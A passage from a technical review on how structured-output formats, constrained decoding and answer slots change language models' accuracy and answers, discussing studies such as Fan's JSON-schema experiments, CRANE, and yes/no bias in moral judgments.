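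Two-pass generation sometimes did better than free form. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points above its free-form baseline and OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points above its own. Conversion alone cannot produce such gains, so the second pass probably supplied some answers missing from the first reply or corrected wrong ones. Some of the 42 improvements may therefore have little to do with the format tax.

The success of these methods also doesn't show whether the request or the decoder causes the loss, because both methods should work under either explanation. In two-pass generation, the model reasons without the format request or the decoding constraint. With hidden thinking, the request is present while the model reasons, but the constraint applies only to the visible reply.

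### Turning the constraint on later

Two-pass generation roughly doubles the number of tokens. Several methods let the model reason freely and apply the mask only at the end, aiming for the same benefit with fewer tokens or with guaranteed valid output.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) switches the mask on and off within a single reply. The prompt and its examples teach the model to put formulas between double angle brackets. The software starts enforcing the grammar when the model writes `<<` and stops after `>>`. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

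CRANE was tested on maths word problems with letters in place of the numbers, where the answer is a formula. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 29% when its output was constrained from the start and 38% with CRANE. But the fully constrained replies averaged about 27 tokens, enough for a formula but no working, so this compares answering without reasoning to reasoning first. Unconstrained reasoning is the better baseline, and it also scored 29%. Across nine models, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unconstrained reasoning. At least some of that gain came from better syntax, since the share of usable formulas from Qwen2.5-Math rose from 82% to 94%.

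Their second task was translating English arguments into formal logic, and even the full constraint allowed reasoning in comments. The constraint alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 32.0% in free form to 39.4%, and CRANE raised it further to 46.3%. A logic program that doesn't compile is wrong whatever reasoning produced it, so enforcing the syntax on such tasks removes some errors, though it may cause others.

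In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues switch from free to constrained output only once. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger, and the software then makes it finish with a short JSON object. Their first version used an opening brace as one of the triggers. Models also write braces in the middle of their working, so the constraint cut the reasoning short and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than 30%. The final version waits for the marker that would have ended the model's reply, and adds 5 to 20 tokens.

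With this method, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 48.9% when its output was constrained from the start. On Shuffled Objects, it scored 39.2% and 15.7%. Gemma 2 9B gained less than 3 points on GSM8K and nothing on Shuffled Objects. The fully constrained condition was also at a disadvantage because the prompt asked for plain text ending in a phrase such as "The final answer is" while the mask forced JSON.

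The comparison with free-form replies mostly reflects how software reads the answer. Llama scored only 1% on Shuffled Objects in free form, although the reasoning was identical, because the software searched for a set phrase. The short JSON object let the software read the same conclusions and sometimes changed a name into the correct option letter.

Reddy and colleagues have the model write a free draft, then write the JSON under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to change. On GSM8K, this method raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500, the method took 13% longer than constrained decoding alone.

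Writing a draft first recovered only part of the loss on MATH-500. Qwen2.5 14B's drafts were right 76.0% of the time, but its final JSON answers were right 58.6% of the time, up from 47.6% without a draft. The benefit depended on how long the draft could be. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.6% with no draft, 29.2% with a draft of up to 256 tokens and 35.0% with one of up to 2,048. If the draft helped only by making JSON more likely, a short one should have worked nearly as well. Most of this model's gain seems to have come from having room to finish its working.

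## Why the same format harms one model and not another

Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score on competition maths. Fan gave the same model similar problems with a JSON prompt and found that its score fell by 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than a point with the same prompt.

Fan attributes such differences to spare capacity. To write valid JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks, field order and types in the same stream of tokens as its reasoning. Fan hypothesizes that these two jobs compete, so a model can do both on problems that are easy for it but reasons less well when it is near its limit. The same schema should then do little harm on easy problems and much more on hard ones, with the largest losses among weaker models.

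### The same content in prose

Fan tested four models on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The free-form prompt was 82 characters long and asked the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked the model to restate and classify the problem, list the known and unknown quantities, name likely mistakes, fill in seven fields for every step, suggest another way to check the result, and give the answer last.

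A model might do worse with this prompt simply because it asks for so much. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt that asks for nearly the same content under plain headings, with no JSON. These are the average scores over three runs, in percent (GPT-4o's XML score comes from one run):

| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
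| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

The extra content lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 9. Putting that content into JSON lowered their scores by a further 28 and 19 points, respectively. On GSM8K, where all four models scored at least 90% in free form, JSON changed each score by at most 4 points.

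The results so far fit the hypothesis. The prose prompt controls for what the model has to write about, but not for the reply's length. A JSON reply repeats the field names for every step, which makes it longer and more likely to be cut off if the software limits reply length.

### Replies that ran out of room

The main experiment capped replies at 2,048 tokens. Haiku's free-form replies never hit this limit, but 49 of its 100 JSON replies did, and 45 of those 49 were marked wrong. The answer was the last field in the JSON, so replies that were cut off usually didn't include it. The other four were probably marked right because Fan's software falls back on the last number in the text. If these figures come from the run in which Haiku scored 53%, it answered correctly in 49 of the 51 replies it finished.

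Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

| Token limit | JSON replies that hit the limit | JSON accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With the highest length limit, Haiku's JSON score was 4.7 points below its free-form score but 3.3 points above its score with detailed prose. Fan gives no prose score at that limit, so it is unclear whether JSON itself lowered Haiku's score once replies were allowed to be long enough.

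Truncation also complicates Fan's analysis of errors. Of 35 problems that Haiku solved in free form but not in JSON, Fan attributes 20 to missing reasoning and suggests that the model stopped its derivation early to fill in the remaining fields. Replies cut off by a token limit would look much the same. Fan also reports that extracting the answer never failed, but software that accepts the last number in a text will nearly always find one.

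A token limit does this kind of damage only when it is too short for the reply. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, where replies averaged about 290 tokens, accuracy was 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with 512. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 made no difference.

GPT-4o mini's score dropped for another reason. None of its JSON replies hit the length limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. This is Fan's best evidence that a large schema can interfere with reasoning even when the model has enough space to finish its reply.

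### How large a schema it takes

Fan also varied the schema. The smallest had only an answer field, the next added a reasoning field, and the third had an approach, a list of steps and an answer. The fourth was the full schema from the main experiment. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | Free-form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Steps and answer | Full schema |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
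| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost more than a point with a reasoning field and an answer field. GPT-4o mini lost 12 points with the list of steps and 23 with the full schema. Only the full schema harmed Haiku, and most of that harm probably came from truncation again.

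Haiku's answer-only score of 89.7% is suspiciously high, because the schema has no room for working and Haiku's free-form replies to these problems often run to hundreds of tokens. When Sin and colleagues asked Haiku for bare answers to AMC 12 problems, it scored about 20%. Haiku probably wrote its working before the JSON, despite the instruction to reply with only the JSON. GPT-4o seems to have followed that instruction, and its score fell to 17%.

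Models could do the same with the two middle schemas, whose prompts don't forbid text outside the JSON. The full schema's prompt does forbid it, so moving to that schema adds a ban on outside text as well as more fields, more nesting and a longer prompt. Fan acknowledges that the experiment changes prompt length, field count and nesting together.

Sonnet's 93.0% with the full schema is also unreliable. When Fan repeated that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic serves the model. But if that change affected only the condition with the largest schema, then the schema did lower the later Sonnet's score by about 30 points. Whether Sonnet resists the schema better than Haiku therefore depends on when Fan ran the test.

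### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Schema size and the token limit account for most of the disagreement about Haiku. Lee and colleagues used a schema with only a reasoning field and an answer field, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's results come close to theirs under similar conditions (accuracy in percent, with JSON requested in the prompt):

| Study | Schema | Token limit for JSON | Free-form | JSON |
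|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| Fan | Reasoning and answer | not stated | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan | Full schema | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Fan | Full schema | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |

The studies also differ in their problems and scoring. MATH-500 includes easier levels, and Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. Neither difference can explain much of Haiku's 36-point loss, because Fan's own two-field schema caused no loss on the hardest level. Lee and colleagues showed that Haiku can reason inside a small JSON object, but their result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a schema that asks for dozens of entries.

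### Reasoning before formatting

Fan also separated the two jobs, using a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in plain language and then, in the same reply, convert the solution to JSON. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% for the full schema and 89.0% in free form. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 56.7%, 37.4% and 59.6%. Fan expresses the benefit as the share of the loss that the model recovers:

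```
recovery = (delayed - simultaneous) / (free-form - simultaneous)

GPT-4o mini: (56.7 - 37.4) / (59.6 - 37.4) = 87%
```

Haiku recovered about 80%. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, higher than its 53.0% in free form, perhaps because the two-phase prompt also gave it a plan to follow.

However, the JSON in the delayed prompt is far smaller than the full schema. It has a restatement of the problem, a list of steps with three fields each, and the answer. Haiku scored 86.0% when it filled in a schema of about that size directly, so the smaller schema alone could explain its recovery. GPT-4o mini scored only 47.1% that way, nearly 10 points less than with the delayed prompt. Reasoning first probably helped that model, though the two scores come from separate batches of runs.

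### Forced function calls

GPT-4o mini did worst when Fan forced it to reply with a function call:

| Method | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free-form | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| JSON request with the full schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

JSON mode, which requires no specific fields, showed a 9-point loss that was not statistically significant. It did significantly better than the full schema, which suggests that the long list of required fields did more harm than the JSON syntax.

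The forced calls contained no text before the function's inputs, so the model couldn't reason in free text first. The calls were 328 tokens long, so the inputs must have contained more than a number. Fan doesn't list the function's fields or their order. If the answer came before the working, much of the 50-point loss would be the usual drop from answering first.

The loss disappeared when the call was optional. GPT-4o mini then made a call in only 8 of 100 replies and scored 57%. GPT-4o also scored 57%, but it wrote text and made a call in 70 of its replies. Claude Haiku scored 88% when it could write text alongside a call.

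### Seven answers out of 133

Lee and colleagues concluded that most recent closed models show little or no format tax. Fan argues that their tests were too easy to reveal it. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a harder American mathematics competition, and the model's score fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON.

That is a difference of seven answers, 128 against 121. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 0.09 on McNemar's test. On the science questions of GPQA, 17 went from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 0.17. Combining the two sets gives a p-value of 0.024, but Fan labels this analysis exploratory. Adding 500 maths problems from a still harder test, where 41 answers changed in one direction and 40 in the other, raises the combined p-value to 0.17. With extended thinking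 turned on, the AIME gap shrank to 2.3 points.

Opus may well have a small format tax, but the AIME result, even if real, fits the capacity hypothesis badly. Fan advises that structured output is safe on tasks where a model scores above 90% without it. Opus scored 96.2%, which should have put it well inside the safe range.

### Is it really spare capacity?

The main difficulty is that nobody has measured spare capacity independently of the losses it should explain. Free-form accuracy on the task can't be the measure, because Haiku and Sonnet score almost the same on the hard problems, 88.7% and 89.3%. GPT-4o mini's results support the same conclusion. It lost 24 points on the Shuffled Objects puzzles, where its free-form score was 90%, but only 8 points on logical deduction, where its free-form score was 79%.

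One of Fan's two substitutes is a model's average free-form score on the other hard benchmarks. In a regression on 4,772 replies, JSON hurt models with higher averages significantly less (p = 0.004). But the replies come from only four models, which differ in many ways besides capacity, including how their developers trained them to produce JSON.

The other substitute is the number of tokens a model needs. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This number does predict which of the two a large schema will harm, but for a simpler reason than competition, which is that a model that writes seven times as much will hit a token limit sooner.

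Small samples add to the uncertainty, because most of Fan's comparisons use only 100 problems, and running them three times doesn't make them more representative of other problems. In a single run, Sonnet appeared to gain 5 points from JSON on the hard problems, but it lost 0.6 points on average over three runs. The losses of 20 points or more in the weaker models are too large to be noise of this kind, but many of the smaller differences could be.

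In tests on other models, losses did not shrink steadily as models got better. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, compared asking small models for JSON with forcing them to follow an answer-only schema. Forcing the schema lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion, but raised the score of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion. The smallest model may have lost less because it had fewer right answers to begin with.

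Ray also had the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turn requests for meetings into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema, although every reply was valid in both conditions. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The model could do the task in JSON, so a general lack of capacity probably didn't cause the drop.

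The most direct test is *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026), which had four models sort pictures of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three likeliest types with probabilities, and another asked for probabilities for all nine. On the first prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 scored 39.4% and MedGemma 27B scored 38.3%. On the second, Mistral scored 3.9 points lower and MedGemma 21.4 points lower. The results were nearly the same with pictures from a different hospital.

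Sinhal and colleagues traced MedGemma's drop in accuracy to a sentence in the nine-type prompt that forbade commentary, reasoning and choosing an answer. Removing that sentence while still asking for nine probabilities raised accuracy by about 19 points. With the sentence gone, asking for nine probabilities instead of three made no detectable difference, so the amount of structure in the reply had little to do with the drop. MedGemma was the only one of the four models with extra medical training, which may or may not be why it reacted so strongly to the instruction.

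Weaker models can also benefit from structure. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) passed facts through a chain of six model calls, using five message formats. The share of facts that survived differed between formats by only 2.3 points with a strong model, but by 20.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where JSON preserved the facts best. This supports the part of Fan's account in which format matters more to weak models, although here the structure helped.

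Fan's experiments show that a bulky schema can cause large losses where a small one causes none, but "capacity" still covers several possible causes. Only one of them, truncation, has a clear mechanism and a direct test.

### When the format is part of the task

A format constraint is more likely to help when a syntax error makes an answer useless, as with CRANE's translations into formal logic. In logical parsing, the model only translates the problem and leaves the reasoning to a separate solver program.

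Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, tested this with 13 open models on logic puzzles and arithmetic word problems. The prompts stayed the same, and only the constraint changed. Here are four of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Runs, free | Correct, free | Runs, constrained | Correct, constrained |
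|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, logic, no examples | 41 | 23 | 90 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic, no examples | 0 | 0 | 99 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic, two examples | 76 | 30 | 100 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, arithmetic, two examples | 95 | 57 | 99 | 38 |

Gemma gained because more than twice as many of its translations ran with the constraint. Among those that ran, the share that gave the right answer barely changed, from 56% without the constraint to 57% with it.

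For the smallest models, even this overstates the benefit. Llama 3.2 1B went from 0% to 19% on the logic puzzles. Its translations ran 57% of the time, and a third of those gave the right answer, about the same as guessing between true, false and undecidable.

Qwen2.5 14B had little to gain from the constraint, because it already wrote valid notation 95% of the time when given examples. With the constraint, the accuracy of its usable translations fell from 60% to 38%. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that larger models can already write the notation well enough, so the distortion from masking outweighs the benefit.

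In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues work out when a mask can't lower accuracy. Suppose that the model has already finished its reasoning and that the correct answer, written in T tokens, fits the required format. Let Z1 to ZT be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of writing that answer:

```
p_masked(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

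No Z can exceed 1, so the mask never lowers the probability of the correct answer. But it may raise the probability of a wrong answer by more, as it did with "not safe" in the earlier example. The proof also assumes that every reply in the wrong format is an error, and it does not cover masks that apply while the model is still reasoning.

A constraint can help more when it excludes more wrong answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' two-pass test on Last Letter, requiring the extracted answer to be exactly four letters long raised the six Qwen models' accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points, with the prompt and the reasoning unchanged.

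## How the answer slot changes which answer is given

A model can be equally accurate in two formats and still give different answers. Accuracy doesn't apply to questions about opinions or values, so the format can only change which answer the model gives. Anyone who asks a model such a question has to choose an answer slot, which is the place in the reply where the answer goes and the set of answers that fit there. The slot may take a letter, "yes" or "no", a number from 1 to 5, or a paragraph.

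### The likeliest letter and the written answer

Many tests never let the model write a reply. The software runs one forward pass, compares the probabilities of the answer letters, and records the most likely letter as the model's answer. This takes little compute, but the model's most likely first word may not be a letter. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.02 and "A" 0.01. The software records C, even if the model would have written "Sure, my answer is A".

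Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two readouts disagree. They gave six chat models 414 questions on public issues from US opinion surveys, each with its options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to find the chosen option in the written replies. The most likely letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain part of the difference, since the 7B model declined to answer about half the questions.

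The paper also used MMLU, whose questions have correct answers. The last two columns of the table give the entropy of the answers to the opinion questions across ten orders of the options. Entropy measures how much the answers varied, and is 0 if the model gives the same answer in all ten orders.

| Model | Mismatch, MMLU | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token | Entropy, written | Entropy, first token |
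|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% | 0.43 | 1.14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Accuracy again hides most of the disagreement. Mixtral's two scores differ by 0.4 points, although its two answers differed on 9% of the questions.

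Written answers were steadier for every model except Mixtral, though the two readouts were nearly equal for Mistral v0.1. Refusals may account for some of this steadiness, because a model that declines a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. They can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 70B refused less than 10% of the questions and its written answers were about as steady as the 7B model's.

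Irrelevant cues also affect the letters. One prompt showed the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

### Yes, no and free text on moral questions

The slot still influences the answer when the model writes it. A model that says "no" when asked whether it approves of an action should say "yes" when asked whether it opposes that action, but models often say "no" to both. The cause could be a bias toward the word "no", toward its position in the list of options, or against agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

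Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in the most thorough recent study of forced choice. It covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Suppose a model says it approves of that course 30% of the time and, asked separately, says it does not oppose it 60% of the time:

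```
stance          = 0.30 + 0.60 - 1 = -0.10
pull to "yes"   = 0.30 - 0.60     = -0.30
```

Both numbers run from -1 to 1. This model has a slight bias against the action and a stronger bias, unrelated to the action, towards the word "no".

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of -0.91, the largest in the study, though some of its data were missing. Huang varied the printed order of "yes" and "no" and found that -0.70 of this came from the word and -0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull was close to zero, at -0.08, but when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever option agreed with the question. Luna would have passed a test that only swaps "approve" for "oppose". Reasoning before the answer greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's pull and about halved Luna's preference for agreeing, to +0.22.

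The slot matters most when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the chance of choosing the rule-breaking course with a logistic curve σ, which turns any number into a probability:

```
p = σ((stance ± pull) / width)
```

The width is small for a model that switches sharply from one choice to the other. If the pull and the width are both 0.2, a model with a stance of 0 chooses the course 73% of the time in one form of the question and 27% in the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. A susceptible model can therefore look robust when it is tested on a set of easy dilemmas.

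Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the 23,035 replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. For each configuration, Huang compared these decisions with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and it was also 0.87 with yes/no answers averaged over balanced forms. This is good evidence of a stable ordering of the dilemmas, though each correlation uses at most 18 of them, and these well-known stories may have been in the models' training data.

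Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, found less agreement between ratings and free text. They described governments restricting a right, for example during a natural disaster, and asked models for either a rating from 1 to 5 or a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then rated. Four people also judged 20 of the scenarios. None of the 11 models differed significantly from them in its direct ratings, but nine did in their paragraphs, mostly by accepting restrictions more readily. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because placing a paragraph on a five-point scale is harder than identifying a stated decision, as Huang's classifiers did. Two human annotators gave the same score only 56% of the time.

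A forced choice also hides how often a model would give a neutral answer if it could. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models in the abstract which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, they prioritize. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose in both settings and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral on the abstract questions. When models could stay neutral on the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to about zero or below. The rankings leave out neutral answers, so in that condition they often rest on very few choices.

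The direction of the change varies. *GYROval* (2026) reviews some studies in which survey answers looked nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options, others in which cultural differences grew once models could answer freely, and others in which the format made little difference.

### From 21 right answers to 79

The slot can have just as large an effect on questions with a correct answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used questions that describe a small invented world and ask about cause and effect. It focused on 80 whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Only the answer slot changed between versions of the prompt. When Qwen2.5 7B had to say "yes" or "no" to whether one thing caused another, it gave the answer supported by the evidence on 21 of the 80 questions (0.263). When it had to choose between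 two labelled arrows, one for each causal direction, it did so on 79 (0.988). Two other slots scored 0.588 and 0.713.

The score measures agreement with the evidence in the prompt, so a model that answers from everyday knowledge does badly. The score also depends on how the options are arranged, because the correct answer was always "Yes" in the first slot and always "A" in the last. A model that always picked A would have scored 1. In a control with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", Qwen chose A less than 40% of the time, which is evidence against such a habit. Swapping the two arrows would test this more directly.

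The two slots also allow different answers. A model can answer "no" to deny a causal link, but the arrows assume a link and only let the model choose its direction. In a further test, Ding and Zhang turned the correct arrow into a sentence, gave it back to the model and asked whether this was a "real" cause. Qwen answered yes 11% of the time, the same rate as without the sentence. It may have interpreted the question as being about the real world, in which case "no" is a reasonable reply.

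To find out whether the model had the evidence-based answer available when it wrote the wrong one, Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on questions that agree with common sense and applied it to the 80 that don't. It recovered the evidence-based answer at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models they tested, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. ("Yes" and "no" were correct about equally often in this comparison.)

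The probe provides evidence, which the score can't, that a model may wrongly answer "no" even when the information is present. It is weaker evidence that the model had reached the right answer and failed to express it. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels they trained the probe on partly coincide with the wording of the question. They built a more controlled set to address this, and the probe was right in all 144 cases. But Qwen2.5 14B's ordinary yes/no answers were also all right, so that set has no gap between the probe and the answers to explain. A probe trained on one wording was also right only 67% of the time on other wordings, where guessing would give 50%.

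Another experiment took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly and replaced the model's internal state on each with its state from a similar question it had answered correctly. The replacement was in the last layer, after which the model only converts the state into token probabilities. The model therefore gave the other question's answer, which happened to be right for 24 of the 42 questions.

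### One answer with several openings

A free-text slot has a problem that lettered options avoid, because the same answer can begin in several ways. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. These are the likeliest first tokens:

| First token | Probability | Begins |
|---|---:|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | a wrong answer |
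| Saint | 0.244 | the right answer |
| C | 0.131 | the right answer |
| St | 0.115 | the right answer |

The three correct openings have a combined probability of 0.490, well above the 0.312 for "Mos". But software that always takes the most probable token picks "Mos" and gives the wrong answer. If the slot offered the two answers as A and B, and the probabilities carried over unchanged, the correct answer would have a probability of 0.490 / (0.490 + 0.312) = 61%, and the software would pick it.

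Yeom and colleagues define a commitment failure as a wrong answer given even though the openings of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and the share rose with model size. They conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge.

The numbers support a narrower conclusion, because in about 80% of these failures the first token matched the right answer and the model went wrong afterwards, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith here, even if the model was already going to write Adam Levine. The model got the first token wrong in only the other 20% or so, as in the cathedral example. For Llama 3.1 70B, those cases make up 170 of 1,659 wrong answers.

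Even among those, splitting the right answer's probability between wordings matters mainly in small models and in models without instruction tuning. In the first-token failures of Llama 3.1 70B, a single opening held on average 99% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was about 1.45 times as probable as all the right openings combined. When a large model fails in this way, it usually gives the wrong answer more probability than all wordings of the right one combined, so grouping the wordings would not correct the error.

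### Spaces, digits and words

Under constrained decoding, allowed tokens that look alike to a reader can lead to different answers. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. The model answered 3 with one set of allowed tokens and 5 with another, though the sets differed only in whether each digit had a space before it.

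They then ran 1.28 million classifications with eight models on four tasks, such as rating the similarity of two sentences or detecting toxic messages. This table shows the correlation with human labels for the smaller model in each family:

| Model | Integer | Decimal from 0 to 1 | Percentage | Binary | Agreement scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.16 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
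| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Phi 3 3B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Decimals did best in all four. A finer scale has an advantage in this kind of comparison, because a binary answer can't reproduce a graded human rating. But percentages are about as fine as decimals and did much worse, so the choice of tokens must matter too.

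Allowing a space or a new line before the answer improved results by 5% to 10% for most models, and allowing one of the two was enough. Writing numbers as words made results worse in every family. Hamilton and Mimno attribute the effect of spaces to training. Many words have two tokens, one with a leading space and one without, and the model learns a separate internal representation for each. In ordinary text, the version with the space is about 2.5 times as common as the one without for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so these models have had more training on it. For Phi the ratio is only 1.66, and the extra space barely changed its results. This pattern fits the explanation, but four families are too few to confirm it.

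### Is one of these the model's real answer?

One view is that a model has an answer and each answer slot distorts it to some degree. The effect of a leading space is hard to explain otherwise, since " 3" and "3" mean the same thing. Huang's results also fit this view, because ratings, free text and balanced yes/no questions all produced much the same ordering of the dilemmas. *MillStone* (2025) also cites research in which large models gave consistent value judgements across languages, paraphrases and question types, sometimes more consistent than people's.

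The opposing view is that changing the answer slot changes the question. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses a story about two pupils who talk to their maths teacher. The girl finds the class too easy, and the boy is afraid of failing. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list but wrote "The boy" in a free answer. When asked to rate the statement that the boy is bad at maths, it strongly disagreed. A model rates each statement separately, so it can agree that both the boy and the girl are bad at maths, which it can't do when choosing from a list of options.

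On 360 such questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of three small models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. Free text also lets a model answer without naming anyone, and all three models did so more often in that format. Merzlyakova and colleagues suggest that training may give a model separate habits for different formats rather than a single underlying attitude. Political tests show a similar split. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves in the political centre, but their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left.

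Each view seems right about some slots. When two slots accept the same answers but differ in details such as spacing, labels or the order of "yes" and "no", it makes sense to treat differences in the model's answers as measurement error and average them out. When a slot rules out the reply a model would otherwise have given, such as "depends", a refusal or "there is no causal link", the forced answer shows only which of the allowed answers the model picks when it can't give that reply.

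It is harder to tell what a model would have answered without the required format. The models in Huang's study nearly always gave a decision when asked for one, while those in Mahajan and colleagues' study often chose "Depends" when it was on the list. The studies used different models and questions, so the list may not fully explain the difference. But a list that includes "Depends" is also a required format, and it may make a model look more undecided than it would in free text.

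## What these effects show about where the answer is computed

Suppose a model replies to Eliza's problem with two sentences of working and then the correct total, $460. It may have worked out the total while reading the question, in which case the working came too late to affect it. It may have needed to write down the $400 and the $60 before it could add them. Or, if the working already ends with "The answer is $460", it may have copied that figure into the answer slot and ignored the rest. These three hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter changes the reply:

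| Change | Answer computed before the reply | Answer computed through the written reasoning | Answer copied from the last one stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first prompt | As accurate as reasoning-first | Less accurate on tasks with several steps | Any later restatement repeats the opening answer, whatever the explanation implies |
| Format without a reasoning field | No loss | A loss on the same tasks | No prediction, because there is nothing to copy |
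| Final answer line deleted from finished reasoning | Same answer | Same answer, if the working is complete | Answer often lost |

No single hypothesis fits all the earlier results. On multi-step maths, answering first removed the benefit of reasoning in the 2022 control, and GPT-4o did far worse when Fan's schema left no room for working. Both results suggest that the models needed the written reasoning. Where a model could recall or recognise the answer, the order of answer and explanation usually made little difference, which suggests that the model computed the answer before writing the explanation.

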